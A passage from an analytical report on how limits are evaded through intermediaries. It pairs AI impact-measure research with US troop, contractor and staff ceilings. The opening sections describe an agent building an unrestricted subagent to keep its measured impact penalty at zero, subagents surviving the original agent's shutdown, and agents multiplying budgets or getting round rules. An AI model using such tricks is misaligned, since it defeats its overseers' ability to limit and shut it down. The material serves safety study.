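Stuart Armstrong found that an agent can escape this penalty by building a helper. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), he describes a robot on a grid, again called A, that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward comes when any robot reaches a red button. A's measured power therefore depends on how quickly it could reach the red button, and equals γ^*d* if the button is *d* moves away. A can assemble a second robot from three parts lying beside it.

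A builds this subagent, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever A wants, and switches it on. Throughout, A could still reach the red button in the same number of moves as before, and the waiting subagent couldn't interfere, so the penalty is zero. From then on A does nothing, which by definition carries no penalty. Two turns later, A's measured power is unchanged, but an unrestricted subagent is working for A's goal.

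A can still evade the improved penalty, which forecasts further ahead by comparing where things would stand if A followed some fixed plan for the next several turns. A can program the subagent to keep A's power the same as long as A follows that plan, and to act without that restriction once A departs from it. The forecasts then show no change, but in reality A departs from the plan immediately. This method fails if the plan is to do nothing, because A really is doing nothing and the subagent can't tell the forecast from reality.

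Another repair compares the world with one in which A had never acted. Suppose it penalises only gains in A's power. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so A has to go the long way round to avoid a penalty. A subagent can take the short route, because A stays where it was. The subagent can't step on the red button, because A could then have earned the red reward just by waiting. It also can't be fully obedient, because A could then order it onto the button. But having to stay off the red button is a much weaker limit than A's, because A can't even move to a position from which it could reach the button sooner.

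Penalising losses of power works better. If A has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalised for that unless the subagent will go there on A's orders. The penalty of Turner and colleagues counts both gains and losses, so a subagent would have to satisfy both sets of restrictions. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could often manage this. He gives the example that if the measure were how much cash he had on him, he could keep the amount low and carry a bank card. *Appendix*, a companion post on how a subagent could become powerful, adds that a powerful subagent has many ways to fix the agent's expected rewards and so keep the penalty very low. These examples were worked out by hand and don't show that a trained agent would find the same tricks.

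The penalty could include the subagent's power, but then someone would have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines that A pushes a boulder towards the blue button instead of building a robot. It makes no sense to ask how quickly the boulder could have reached the red button if it had wanted to, and a robot with a fixed program isn't very different. A rule for what counts as a subagent is therefore about as hard to write as the list of intermediaries that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

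Another fix drops the auxiliary rewards and penalises the agent for becoming better able to earn its own reward, *R*. This seems more promising because a subagent that would press the blue button for A raises the reward A can expect, so the penalty applies without anyone having to identify the subagent. But the penalty also applies when the agent gets better at the job it's supposed to do, so designers have to decide how much improvement to allow.

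*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty method to other measures of impact and adjusts λ as the agent runs, which gives statistical guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But adjusting λ doesn't help when a subagent holds the measured impact at zero, because the penalty is then zero for any value of λ.

### Shutdown has to pass to subagents

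The same problem affects off-switches, because an agent could shut down when told to and leave its subagents running. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, is about designing agents that accept correction and shutdown, and it requires that such agents pass their shutdown behaviour on to whatever they build.

An agent might build subagents without an off-switch even if it had no wish to avoid shutdown. It might build them because they are an efficient way to do the job, and leave out the switch because its goal gives it no reason to include one. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to leave it out. *The shutdown problem* gives the example of digital agents that copy themselves to new servers. In either case, the subagents would continue the work after someone shut down the original agent.

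### Transitive limits

Lampson's second rule and the requirement in *Corrigibility* are both transitive limits, meaning they also cover anyone or anything acting for the limited party. Some staffing laws apply the same principle to people by counting contractors and officials on loan from other agencies.

An agent is usually allowed to pass on only the permissions it has. Bucci and colleagues describe a chain in which Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. Each receives some or all of the previous person's permissions. When Dave makes a request, the system checks every link before granting it. Alice can withdraw what she gave Bob without affecting anyone else she has delegated to. If Dave misuses his access, each person in the chain knows whom to hold responsible.

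This rule doesn't cover the case of A and B, because B already has its own permission to send messages and A has nothing to pass on. Closing that gap would mean restricting B, whenever it acts for A, to what both agents may do. That would often make B useless. A bank teller, for example, is there to do things that customers may not, such as taking money out of the drawer. Customers' authority stays small because the teller pays out only what is in their accounts. Designers can limit A in the same way by giving it access to a narrow service, such as one that sends a fixed reminder, instead of to an agent that can send any message.

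Karp, who also edits the draft by Bucci and colleagues, argues that forbidding agents to delegate at all makes systems less secure. Suppose someone has permission to read and change a database and wants to run a program they only partly trust, which needs only to read it. If they can't delegate just the permission to read, they may give the program their own login, which also lets it make changes. Nobody can then tell from the records who did what. In this report's terms, the ban binds in the count, since nobody records a delegation, but it doesn't bind in effect.

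Karp would rather use a soft limit, asking people not to delegate and to justify any exceptions. He argues that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them from doing their job. It's less clear that this would work for AI agents, which Bucci and colleagues describe as prone to getting round rules to finish a task. They would instead enforce strict limits on agents' permissions, so that an agent can't do certain things even if it tries. This seems more likely to work, though neither text reports an experiment.

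Permissions and budgets need different rules, because an agent can copy a permission any number of times. If agent A may email customers, it can give that permission to five subagents. None of them can do anything A can't, but together they can send five times as many emails. To limit the total, the agents need a budget that A can't copy.

Ye and Tan's conservation laws limit the combined budget of an agent and its subagents. If an agent has a budget of 100, keeps 25 and gives 15 to each of five subagents, the total is 25 + 5 × 15 = 100. The total stays at or below 100 even if the subagents divide their shares among subagents of their own.

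If each subagent instead receives a fresh 100, the total is 600, as with the dinner agent's five subagents. If each of those can start five more, each with its own 100, the total rises to 3,100, and another generation brings it to 15,600. The individual budgets don't stop this growth, so it continues until some other limit does, such as a cap on the number of agents.

If A divides its budget among subagents, it has to guess how much each will need. One subagent may run out at 15 with its work nearly done while another leaves 10 unused. A shared pool of 100 avoids this waste, provided the software prevents several subagents from using the same last few units at once.

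## What happened when the United States capped its deployed forces?

Governments at war also work through others. A government that may send only 55 soldiers can still hire contractors, train local troops or bomb from bases in another country, and a ceiling on soldiers limits none of this unless the counting rule includes it. American presidents and members of Congress have set such ceilings since at least the Vietnam War. In El Salvador, Colombia, Afghanistan and Iraq, auditors, journalists or the Pentagon later counted people whom the official figures had left out, so we can see what the ceilings changed.

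### El Salvador: 55 trainers

During the 1980s, El Salvador's government fought a civil war against left-wing guerrillas. The United States gave it money, weapons and military trainers, and the Salvadoran armed forces grew from about 12,000 in 1980 to about 67,000 in 1989. Many in Washington feared that American combat troops would follow the trainers, as they had in Vietnam.

The limit of 55 trainers never became law. According to GAO's *El Salvador* (1990), a study by Congress's audit agency, a State Department official told senators in March 1981 that 54 American military personnel were working with Salvadoran forces and that this number wasn't a limit. Over the next two years, several congressional committees proposed a cap of 55, but Congress enacted none. In August 1983, President Reagan announced that he would keep to 55.

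Hamilton (2015), who ran public affairs at the American embassy from 1982 to 1986, describes the limit in *El Salvador in the 1980s* as something like a handshake deal. By his account, members of Congress asked at a public hearing how many men were in El Salvador, and officials checked with their staff and said about 55. The members asked whether they could accept that number as a limit, and the officials checked again and said yes. As long as the administration kept to it, congressional leaders wouldn't seek a confrontation over the War Powers Act, a 1973 law meant to stop presidents from sending forces into battle without Congress's consent.

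The deal didn't settle who counted toward the limit. Embassy staff worked out most of the counting rule and cleared it informally with Washington. Marine guards and the defence attaché's staff never counted. The Military Group, the office that ran the aid programme, counted at first, but in September 1983 it was about to grow from 6 people to 11, which would have left room for only 44 trainers. The State Department therefore declared that the limit covered only people who trained Salvadoran forces. Medical trainers also stopped counting. Hamilton says this was because wounded Salvadoran soldiers were dying for lack of skilled medics. Officials discussed the new definition with the staffs of congressional leaders, who raised no significant objections.

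By early 1990, most of the American military personnel in the country didn't count toward the cap. GAO reviewed the embassy's personnel lists for January to March and found an average of 134 personnel.

| Group | Average number | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 48 | Yes |
| Marine guards at the embassy | 22 | No |
| Defence attaché's office, including visitors | 15 | No |
| Helicopter crews and mechanics | 14 | No |
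| Military Group | 12 | No |
| Medical trainers | 10 | No |
| Radio operators | 5 | No |
| Other administrative staff | 4 | No |
| Others on temporary duty | 4 | No |

Some of these exclusions are easy to justify, since a Marine who guards the embassy isn't training anybody, but others are more doubtful. In 1985, three members of Congress complained that more than 100 American military personnel were in the country under a supposed cap of 55. They recommended exempting only the guards and the attaché's office, but Congress took no action. Under their rule, the average in early 1990 would have been 97 instead of 48.

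The Military Group also customarily did not count anyone who stayed for 14 days or less, whatever they did. In the summer of 1989, for example, it counted two instructors who taught a month-long course in psychological operations, but not the eight people who helped them for 11 days. GAO checked 36 days between October 1988 and March 1990 and found that on 15 of them, people on temporary duty were doing training work but the group did not count them towards the limit.

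This loophole made little difference to the total. When GAO included these people, the count went above 55 on only four of the 15 days, reaching 56, 57, 63 and 66. The two highest figures came from a Special Forces exercise in autumn 1989. The Military Group left those soldiers out partly because the exercise was supposed to test the Americans' own ability to train foreign troops, but the first team did this by training a company of 160 Salvadorans. GAO looked at only two days a month, so it could have missed other short visits.

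There is good evidence that the limit of 55 trainers kept the count lower than it would otherwise have been, because the Military Group went to some trouble to stay within it. In August 1989 the group's operations officer forecast that 58 trainers would be in the country by mid-November, and his office prepared to delay two arrivals and send other trainers on leave. Neither step was needed, because several people never came. Hamilton recalls that trainers sometimes got an urgent order to fly to Panama and stay there until sent for, because new arrivals were about to push the count above 55.

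Hamilton thinks the limit also constrained US involvement in practice. In his view, it permanently ruled out "Americanizing" the fight, and officials who opposed sending more troops never had to use political capital to refuse. He also credits the limit with helping the Military Group's commanders get better people. With so few places to fill, they could ask for the best in the armed forces and often got them, which was a way to get more out of a capped number.

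Hamilton is defending a policy he helped to carry out, and nobody can check what would have happened without the limit. But the outcome fits his account. He says the United States never had more than about 200 military personnel in El Salvador on any given day, although for a few years only Israel and Egypt received more American aid. It's harder to say how much the limit of 55 trainers contributed to this outcome. The administration also promised Congress that its trainers wouldn't go into combat with Salvadoran troops, and it disciplined the few who did and sent them home. That promise might have kept Americans out of the fighting even with 200 trainers.

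Salvadoran soldiers continued to fight the war with American training and equipment. This was the agreed policy, not a way around the limit. It is evidence that the limit failed only if the limit was meant to reduce America's overall part in the war, rather than just the number of Americans who might be drawn into it.

### Colombia: a ceiling on Americans

In 2000 Congress approved $1.3 billion for Plan Colombia, a campaign against the Colombian drug trade, and this time it wrote the limits into law. The United States could deploy no more than 500 military personnel and 300 civilian contractors in support of the plan. Officials can't redefine a statute as easily as an informal agreement, but this one limited the number of "United States individual civilians", so the State Department counted only contractors who were US citizens.

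The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Pilots Hired to Boost U.S. Drug War* (2001) reported the results the following year. DynCorp, the largest contractor, employed 335 civilians in Colombia, fewer than a third of them US citizens. Other contractors employed an estimated 60 to 80 Americans. More than 400 civilians were therefore working on the programme, but fewer than 200 of them counted towards the limit of 300. The State Department had also told DynCorp to recruit up to 50 Latin American pilots, including Guatemalans, Peruvians and Colombians, to fly Colombian soldiers into drug-growing areas.

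The State Department had considered beforehand whether to count the foreigners. An embassy official told the Los Angeles Times that staff had at first discussed being "totally virtuous" and counting them, but decided against it after a heated debate. Other officials pointed out that many of the foreign employees were Colombian secretaries and drivers. Without the Colombians, they said, the total would stay below 300 even with the Peruvian and Guatemalan pilots included.

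There were also reasons to hire these pilots apart from the ceiling. They spoke fluent Spanish, which many of the American contractors did not, and DynCorp said it couldn't find enough qualified people in the United States. So it isn't certain that the ceiling caused the hiring, especially as the number of Americans was still well below 300 in August 2001. But officials expected it to approach 300 by December, and each foreign pilot left room under the ceiling for another American.

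Embassy officials said that using foreign pilots also reduced the risk of an American being shot down. Hiring foreigners served the cap's purpose if Congress wanted to keep Americans from dying in Colombia's civil war, but defeated it if Congress wanted to limit the size of the operation that the United States was paying for. Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, called the practice a loophole and said that most members had understood the cap to mean 300 people of any nationality. An aide to Senator Patrick Leahy conceded that the State Department might be within the law, but thought that it should have told Congress.

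By then Congress was already arguing about the ceiling. The Bush administration, worried about reaching it, had tried to remove all limits on American personnel. The House refused and voted instead for a combined ceiling of 800, including no more than 500 military personnel. The amendment would also require the president to report to Congress before hiring more than 300 contractors, according to the office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, who co-sponsored it. She had introduced another bill to stop the government from paying private companies for military or police work anywhere in the Andes, which would have covered DynCorp's pilots regardless of nationality.

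Congress had written a rule in the 1970s that would have closed part of this gap. Section 656 of the Foreign Assistance Act allowed no more than 200 American government personnel in Cambodia, including contract employees. It also allowed the United States to pay, "directly or indirectly", no more than 85 third-country nationals (people neither American nor Cambodian) there. The word "indirectly" would cover pilots whom the government hires through a company like DynCorp. In Colombia, the same rule would have limited how many Peruvians and Guatemalans the United States could pay, but not how many Colombians.

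Congress added section 656 in February 1972 and repealed it in 1978, according to a note in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. It's difficult to say how much the ceiling achieved alone, because Congress also refused to pay for American ground combat troops or military advisers in Cambodia, as another note in the Code records. That ban would have kept Americans out of these roles regardless of the ceiling. But the two numbers show that lawmakers had seen the problem of foreign substitutes almost thirty years before Plan Colombia.

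After the foreign pilots came to light, the reports to Congress still covered only Americans. President George W. Bush (2002), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on United States Individuals Involved*, gave totals of 170 military personnel and 228 American contractors that July. Bush (2003), in a letter with the same title, gave totals of 208 and 279 in January. Both letters state that the numbers had not exceeded the ceilings in the previous three months. This was no doubt true, but Congress couldn't have learned from the totals how many foreigners the United States was paying.

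By January 2004 the law allowed 400 US military personnel and 400 contractors in Colombia. O'Connell (2004), in *Legislation to Extend U.S. Personnel Cap in Colombia*, a memo to the secretary of defence, warned that requirements were "pushing the limits of this cap" and argued for raising it to 800 military personnel and 600 contractors. The Colombian army was planning a new offensive, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to send more people to support it. Congress approved the higher numbers that October.

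The best evidence that the old ceilings limited what the United States could do comes from the State Department's explanation of the change. *State Dept. Explains Need for More U.S. Personnel in Colombia* (Green, 2004) reports that the ceilings had forced the United States to delay or cancel some training and some logistical, administrative and technical support. The department had an interest in saying so, since it wanted more people. But if foreign contractors could have done all this work equally well, officials would have had little reason to spend most of a year asking Congress to allow more Americans.

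### Afghanistan and Iraq: helicopters without their mechanics

As American forces withdrew from Afghanistan, and later when some returned to Iraq to fight Islamic State, President Obama's White House capped the number of troops in each country. The military calls these caps force management levels. The president set them without legislation and could change them. In 2016 he dropped a plan to cut the force in Afghanistan to 5,500 by the end of that year and settled on about 8,400. *Force Management Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan; Readiness and Strategic Considerations* (2017), the transcript of a December 2016 House Armed Services Committee hearing, gives the exact caps as 8,448 for Afghanistan from January 2017 and 5,262 for Iraq.

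Army aviation is the clearest example of how commanders stayed under the caps. In 2015 the 101st Combat Aviation Brigade went to Afghanistan with just over 800 of its more than 2,800 soldiers, according to a Federal News Network report on testimony by Lieutenant General Kevin Mangum, a senior officer in the Army's training command. Many of the 2,000 left behind were mechanics. The few mechanics who went did only the minimum needed to launch and recover aircraft, and contractors did all the maintenance.

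Nobody seems to know exactly what the contractors cost. Vicky Hartzler, who chaired the hearing, had asked the Pentagon for a figure and hadn't received one. Before he testified, Jim Dubik, a retired lieutenant general, phoned some friends in Army aviation, who told him that a brigade's aircraft needed 400 to 500 civilian mechanics at a cost of about $100 million a year. That is $200,000 to $250,000 per mechanic. Dubik called his friends' estimate a ballpark figure and said he wouldn't take it "as gospel", but Federal News Network states the $100 million as a fact. General John Nicholson, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, put the cost at "tens of millions of dollars" (Baldor, 2017, *Pentagon admits U.S. has more troops in Afghanistan than previously reported*).

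Whatever the exact sum, the government was paying twice, because the Army still had to pay the mechanics at home. They had little to do while most of their helicopters were abroad. Mangum said that the mechanics were losing their skills and that aviation brigades weren't meeting their readiness targets. The helicopters in Afghanistan kept flying, but the cap made them more expensive to fly and left the Army less prepared for its next war.

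Contract mechanics were only one of the substitutes. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016) describes several ways in which the military got more done under the caps:

- It relied on the forces of partner countries to do the fighting, with American advice.
- It used airpower in place of American ground troops. Coalition aircraft dropped more than 57,000 munitions in the campaign against Islamic State between August 2014 and late 2016.
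- It sent special operations forces abroad more often.
- It made more use of contractors and of troops on temporary duty.

All of these substitutes had drawbacks. The bombing ran down American stocks of some weapons, and the pace of deployments strained special operations forces. GAO doesn't treat the substitutes as evasion, and some were central to the strategy. For example, the Iraqi army was supposed to lead the battle for Mosul. But because of the substitutes, the number of American troops in a country was a poor measure of how much force the United States was using there.

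Temporary duty is the most questionable item on the list. It usually means a short trip for a specific purpose, such as showing a unit how to use new equipment. Stars and Stripes' *Lawmakers question Iraq and Afghanistan troop caps, use of contractors* reported that the military had come to use it for stays of up to 90 days in war zones, because these troops didn't count towards the caps. Martha McSally, a congresswoman and former Air Force pilot, told the hearing that whole units had gone to fight in Helmand Province on temporary duty, which she called "insane". This was the same kind of exclusion as the 14-day custom in El Salvador, but it affected far more people.

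In August 2017, under a new president, the Pentagon published a more complete count of about 11,000 troops in Afghanistan, when the cap was still understood to be 8,400. The new total included troops on temporary duty, troops assigned to combat support agencies and some counterterrorism forces, but still left out units that had arrived to replace others that hadn't yet gone home (Army Times, 2017). The old counting rule had therefore missed at least 2,600 people, or nearly a quarter of the force. Officials also told Baldor that more than 7,000 American troops were in Iraq, where the Pentagon had consistently reported 5,262, and at least 1,500 were in Syria, where it had acknowledged 503.

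### Did contractors replace soldiers overall?

Nicholson told senators in February 2017 that the military had to "substitute contractors for soldiers in order to meet the force manning levels". The Congressional Research Service (2017), which does research for Congress, wrote that the number of contractors per soldier had risen, but it was difficult to tell whether this supported his claim. The figures below come from a later edition of the same study, *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters, 2021), and cover all Pentagon contractors in Afghanistan, of any nationality.

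| Period | US troops | Contractors | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2011 | 94,100 | 113,491 | 1.2 |
| October–December 2013 | 43,300 | 78,136 | 1.8 |
| October–December 2014 | 10,600 | 39,609 | 3.7 |
| October–December 2015 | 8,930 | 30,455 | 3.4 |
| April–June 2017 | 8,300 | 23,525 | 2.8 |

Between late 2011 and late 2014, the number of troops fell by 89% and the number of contractors by only 65%. Commanders may have been replacing troops with contractors, or contractors may have taken longer to leave because there were bases to close and equipment to send home. After 2015, when the caps were at their tightest, the number of contractors fell by 23% and the number of troops by only 7%, which is the opposite of what one would expect if commanders were replacing soldiers with contractors on a large scale.

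Nicholson could still be right. Contractors also cook, build, translate and guard bases, so their total can fall even while some of them take over soldiers' jobs. The 400 to 500 mechanics in Dubik's estimate would make up only about 2% of the contractors in Afghanistan, too few to stand out in these figures. There is solid evidence that contractors replaced soldiers in Army aviation, but the totals don't show that this happened across the whole force.

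In its defence bill for 2018, the House of Representatives tried to discourage replacing soldiers with contractors, but the final version only required the Pentagon to brief Congress on its plans to avoid doing so where practicable. In late 2017 the Pentagon stopped publishing the number of troops in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, so outsiders could no longer check whether contractors were replacing them. The Pentagon said this would protect the troops, because an enemy could learn from changes in their numbers. Peters could therefore give contractor figures up to 2020, but no official troop figures to compare them with.

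### What the caps were for

Carter Ham, a retired general who had led American forces in Africa, defended the caps at the 2016 hearing. In his view, a cap shows commanders how large a commitment the president has decided to make, stops a mission from growing without approval, and helps the Pentagon divide its forces among regions. He thought the president should set the number only at the end of planning, after hearing the full range of options. A planner who starts from a number may never propose the best option.

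Ham acknowledged that commanders had found "ways to get around" the cap. He didn't think the president had meant them simply to swap soldiers for contractors, and he said that using temporary duty just to stay below the number probably circumvented the intent. On his account, a cap is partly a message about intent. That makes it more like a soft limit than it looks, because counting can enforce the number, but only commanders who want to respect the intent will follow it.

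McSally asked what that intent was. If the caps were meant to save money, she argued, they had failed, because the substitutes probably cost more than the soldiers. If they were meant to protect American lives, they had failed too, because an American contractor in a war zone faces about the same risk as a soldier. She also complained that commanders were spending a great deal of time on workarounds instead of on the mission.

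These criticisms are fair, but the caps may have had other purposes. Jim Cooper, who opened for the Democrats at the hearing, thought voters wanted to know that the country wouldn't "mindlessly escalate". The caps did better by this measure. Even the fuller count of 11,000 was about a ninth of the force in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, though the decision to withdraw probably explains more of that fall than the caps do. The Iraqi government was sensitive about the number of American troops in its country. If the cap was meant to reassure Iraqis, the published figure may have mattered as much as the real one, and an undercount would have worked until somebody exposed it.

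Cary Russell, who testified for GAO, described another way a cap can restrain a military. A number announced early "almost serves as an appetite suppressant", he said, because commanders stop asking for troops they don't expect to get. He had heard this only anecdotally, and he saw it as a drawback, since the president then never learns what commanders think they need. But someone who wants a smaller war would want the cap to have this effect, because commanders who drop a request don't need contractors to fill it.

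Contractors were also harder to reassign than the soldiers they replaced. Dubik found them good at the work they were hired for, but giving them a new task required a new contract, whereas a soldier who works as a cook can guard a convoy when necessary. When Dubik was in charge of training Iraqi forces in 2008, changing a contract for developing the police took eight months, and in the meantime he and his successor had people with the wrong skills.

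Advising a foreign army was even harder to hand over. Dubik believed that the Afghan army needed American help at every level, from combat units up to the defence ministry, and guessed that the cap allowed too few troops to provide it at every level at once. If he was right, the cap limited what the advisory mission could do, while in helicopter maintenance it mostly changed who did the work and what it cost. We would expect this difference from the earlier example of an agent with two inputs, since mechanics could be hired but few experienced military advisers could.

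## What happened when Congress capped staff or barred agencies from acting?

Congress has capped civilian staff as well as armies. In 1950 Representative Jamie Whitten of Mississippi, who wanted to limit spending during the Korean War, wrote an amendment that capped the federal government at two million permanent employees. According to Paul Light's Brookings commentary *The true size of government is nearing a record high*, Whitten told a House committee in 1954 that he chose two million because that many "permanent folks" seemed enough to him. Congress repealed the amendment in the 1960s, but federal employment stayed close to two million for decades afterwards.

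### Two million employees and everyone else

Light's main finding is that federal employment barely changes, while the number of people working under federal contracts and grants rises and falls by millions. These people build weapons, write software and maintain roads. Whitten's ceiling didn't count them because it covered only permanent federal employees, just as the cap in Colombia didn't count foreign pilots.

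Nobody keeps a headcount of these workers, so Light estimates it from spending. Federal records show what each contract or grant paid for and how much it cost. Analysts put these amounts into a model of the American economy, which estimates how many jobs the money supported at contractors and their subcontractors. Light (2000), in *Pressure to Grow*, gave these results, in millions of full-time jobs:

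| | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| Contractor jobs | 6.45 | 6.00 | 5.89 | 5.55 |
| Grant-funded jobs | 2.42 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.53 |

He later extended his estimates to 2015 in the Volcker Alliance's *The True Size of Government*. He estimated that the government added almost 1.4 million contract and grant workers between 2002 and 2005, as it fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. The number of these workers per federal employee rose from 2.3 in 2002 to 3 in 2005 and 3.4 in 2010, then fell.

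These ratios don't fit the table, in which there were already 4.5 contract and grant workers per civil servant in 1999. The two studies also give different totals for the 1984 workforce, including soldiers. The earlier total is roughly 14 million and the later one almost 10 million, a gap about twice the size of the civil service. Part of the gap may arise because the later study leaves out jobs that depend on the workers' own spending. Because the model estimates jobs from dollars spent, higher prices may also be counted as more workers. So the trend within either study is more reliable than the exact numbers.

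### Did the ceiling cause the contracting?

In some offices, staff cuts clearly led to contracting. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, shed 3,105 employees, or 45% of its staff, while the Clinton administration was trying to cut 273,000 federal jobs. Most of them went straight to a new employee-owned company that did the same work for the agency under a no-bid contract. According to the Volcker Alliance study, contract workers also filled most of the vacancies during a 90-day hiring freeze in 2017.

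But government-wide figures for the 1990s suggest that agencies weren't mainly replacing civil servants with contractors. The civil service shrank by 17% between 1990 and 1999, and contractor jobs also fell by 14%, mostly because the Cold War had ended and the Defense and Energy departments needed fewer weapons. Contracting also grew where there was no shortage of civil servants. The Justice Department, for example, gained 46,000 civil servants and 69,500 contractor jobs over the same period.

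In the Brookings commentary, Light calls the pressure to stay at or below two million the biggest reason for using contract and grant workers. But in the Volcker Alliance study, he concludes that war and peace affect the size of the workforce much more than caps, cuts and freezes do. Both can be true if wars and recessions determine how much work the government has, and the ceiling affects how much of that work goes to outsiders. Agencies also have other reasons to use contractors. Federal hiring takes two to three times as long as hiring elsewhere, and contract jobs end when the contract does, which suits a temporary war. Without any ceiling, the government would probably have employed more civil servants but still sent many contractors to Iraq.

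The law can't explain much after its repeal, but politicians still had a headcount they didn't want voters to see them exceed. Light points out that even a small rise in federal employment can cause public outrage, whereas there is no comparable count of contract workers.

Whitten had wanted to save money, but it's doubtful that contracting did. The watchdog group POGO compared 35 occupations and found that contractors cost the government more than its own employees in 33 of them. The contractors' trade association replied that such averages don't show which option is cheaper for any particular job.

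### A ceiling that counts borrowed staff

Congress wrote a much broader counting rule for the National Security Council (NSC), the body through which the president coordinates foreign and military policy. The council's staff grew from 40 people in 1991 to nearly 400 in 2016, according to Cancian's *Limiting Size of NSC Staff* (2016). Former defence secretaries Robert Gates and Leon Panetta complained that the White House had started to meddle in operations. Gates said it "drove me nuts" that NSC staffers called commanders in the field and second-guessed them. Some people thought that a smaller staff would have to confine itself to strategy, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Right-Sizing” the National Security Council Staff?* explains.

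The House of Representatives proposed requiring the Senate's approval for the president's national security adviser if the staff grew beyond 100. The Senate proposed a hard limit of 150. Cancian preferred the House's version because he doubted that the Constitution lets Congress set an absolute limit on the president's own staff. The Obama administration objected that an arbitrary cut could weaken the staff's ability to coordinate policy. Congress chose a hard limit anyway, but raised it to 200.

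Section 3021(e)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* limits the National Security Council's professional staff to 200 people. The total includes the council's own employees, people detailed from other agencies, contractors serving on the staff, and anyone else serving on or affiliated with it. The limit took effect in June 2018.

The words "detailed to" matter most, because the NSC borrows most of its experts from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (NPR, 2025). A ceiling on the council's own employees would not have counted them. "Under contract to serve on" covers the substitutes that agencies used under Whitten's ceiling. Covering both groups makes the rule a transitive limit, though only for people who work on the staff itself. The rule also exempts anyone "serving substantially in support or administrative positions", so somebody has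 to decide whether an assistant who also drafts policy papers, for example, is support staff.

The exemption makes it hard to tell whether presidents have obeyed the limit. NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished National Security Council* reports that the council had as many as 310 staff at one point in Donald Trump's first term, just over 100 policy experts at the end of that term, and roughly 200 staff under Joe Biden. In May 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported a staff of 350, which Trump and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, planned to cut by about half. That total doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, since it may include many support staff. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, the council had fewer than 50 policy experts, according to NOTUS, though it had begun to rehire. Kelly Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who worked for the council under Obama, still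 described it as "skeletal" in 2026.

A ceiling of 200 can't explain why the staff fell to 50. Trump wanted a smaller staff, and a White House official told Axios that the aim was to gut the "Deep State". The ceiling may have restrained Biden, whose staff was about as large as the law allowed, but the figure for his staff comes from a single former staffer, who may have counted differently.

After the cuts, many of the NSC's powers went to the State and Defense departments, roughly as critics of a large staff had wanted. But Adams-Smith writes that an informal circle of relatives, special envoys and business advisers has also come to dominate policy. People who advise the president without joining the NSC staff probably don't count toward the limit on its size, however broadly Congress worded that limit.

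### The Boland Amendments

A small staff can still run operations. In the 1980s one NSC staffer, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, ran a secret programme to supply a rebel army.

The rebels were the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government with weapons and money from the CIA. The *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988) traces how Congress tightened its limits on this aid. In December 1982, an amendment by Representative Edward Boland banned the use of federal money to overthrow Nicaragua's government. A year later, Congress capped spending on the Contras at $24 million. In October 1984, after news that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours, a second Boland Amendment banned military aid by any agency or entity involved in intelligence activities.

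This last rule barred both direct and indirect support, but only by the agencies it described. The president's Intelligence Oversight Board decided that the NSC wasn't an intelligence agency and could therefore carry on, according to the Levin Center (2022), which studies congressional oversight. The CIA had prepared for the change before the ban passed. In May 1984, one of its officers told Contra leaders that North would replace him if Congress cut off aid.

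Other governments supplied most of the money. That same month, Saudi Arabia's ambassador agreed to give the Contras $1 million a month. *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) puts the total from foreign countries at $34 million between June 1984 and early 1986, with another $2.7 million from private donors. The Contras grew from 9,500 people in June 1984 to more than 16,000 by April 1985.

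North also needed somebody to buy and deliver the weapons. He recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, who set up a private organisation with a business associate, Albert Hakim. They called it the Enterprise, and it had its own planes, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. It also sold American missiles to Iran at a profit, and some of that profit went to the Contras on North's orders.

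According to North, the CIA's director, William Casey, hoped to keep the Enterprise permanently, to run covert operations without Congress's knowledge. North was already using private money to get round another limit, the government's policy of not paying ransom. The businessman Ross Perot put up $2 million to free two American hostages in Lebanon, but the plan collapsed in June 1986 because the captors wanted the money first.

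Working through the Enterprise had drawbacks even for North. It had its own interests, and most of the profit from the missile sales stayed in its accounts instead of reaching the Contras.

People disagreed about whether any of this broke the Boland Amendment. A White House file in the Reagan Library quotes the defence that officials mostly shared information and talked to other governments, activities that the amendment often didn't cover and that Congress had no constitutional power to restrict. The *Executive Summary* of Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh's final report concludes that organising support for the Contras violated the ban.

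In another Reagan Library file, the congressional committees argue that the Constitution lets the government pay for its activities only with money that Congress has appropriated, and that ignoring this rule was a "far more basic" violation than breaking the amendment. This seems the better argument, because it applies to every government office, whether or not it counts as an intelligence agency, and to money from any source.

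The ban was meant to end American military support for the Contras, but American officials continued to organise that support. CIA officers and the ambassador to Costa Rica also helped, so even the agencies that the ban plainly covered didn't fully obey it. The ban may still have made it harder to help the Contras, and nobody knows how much the CIA would have given them without it.

### Counting rules, intermediaries and detection

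| Limit | What it covered | Who could do the work instead | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitten Amendment | Permanent federal employees | Contract and grant workers | By estimating jobs from spending records |
| NSC staff cap | Professional staff, including borrowed and contract staff | Other departments, informal advisers | By asking the White House, or from leaks |
| Boland Amendment of 1984 | Agencies involved in intelligence | NSC staff, foreign governments, private donors, the Enterprise | By investigating people who denied it |

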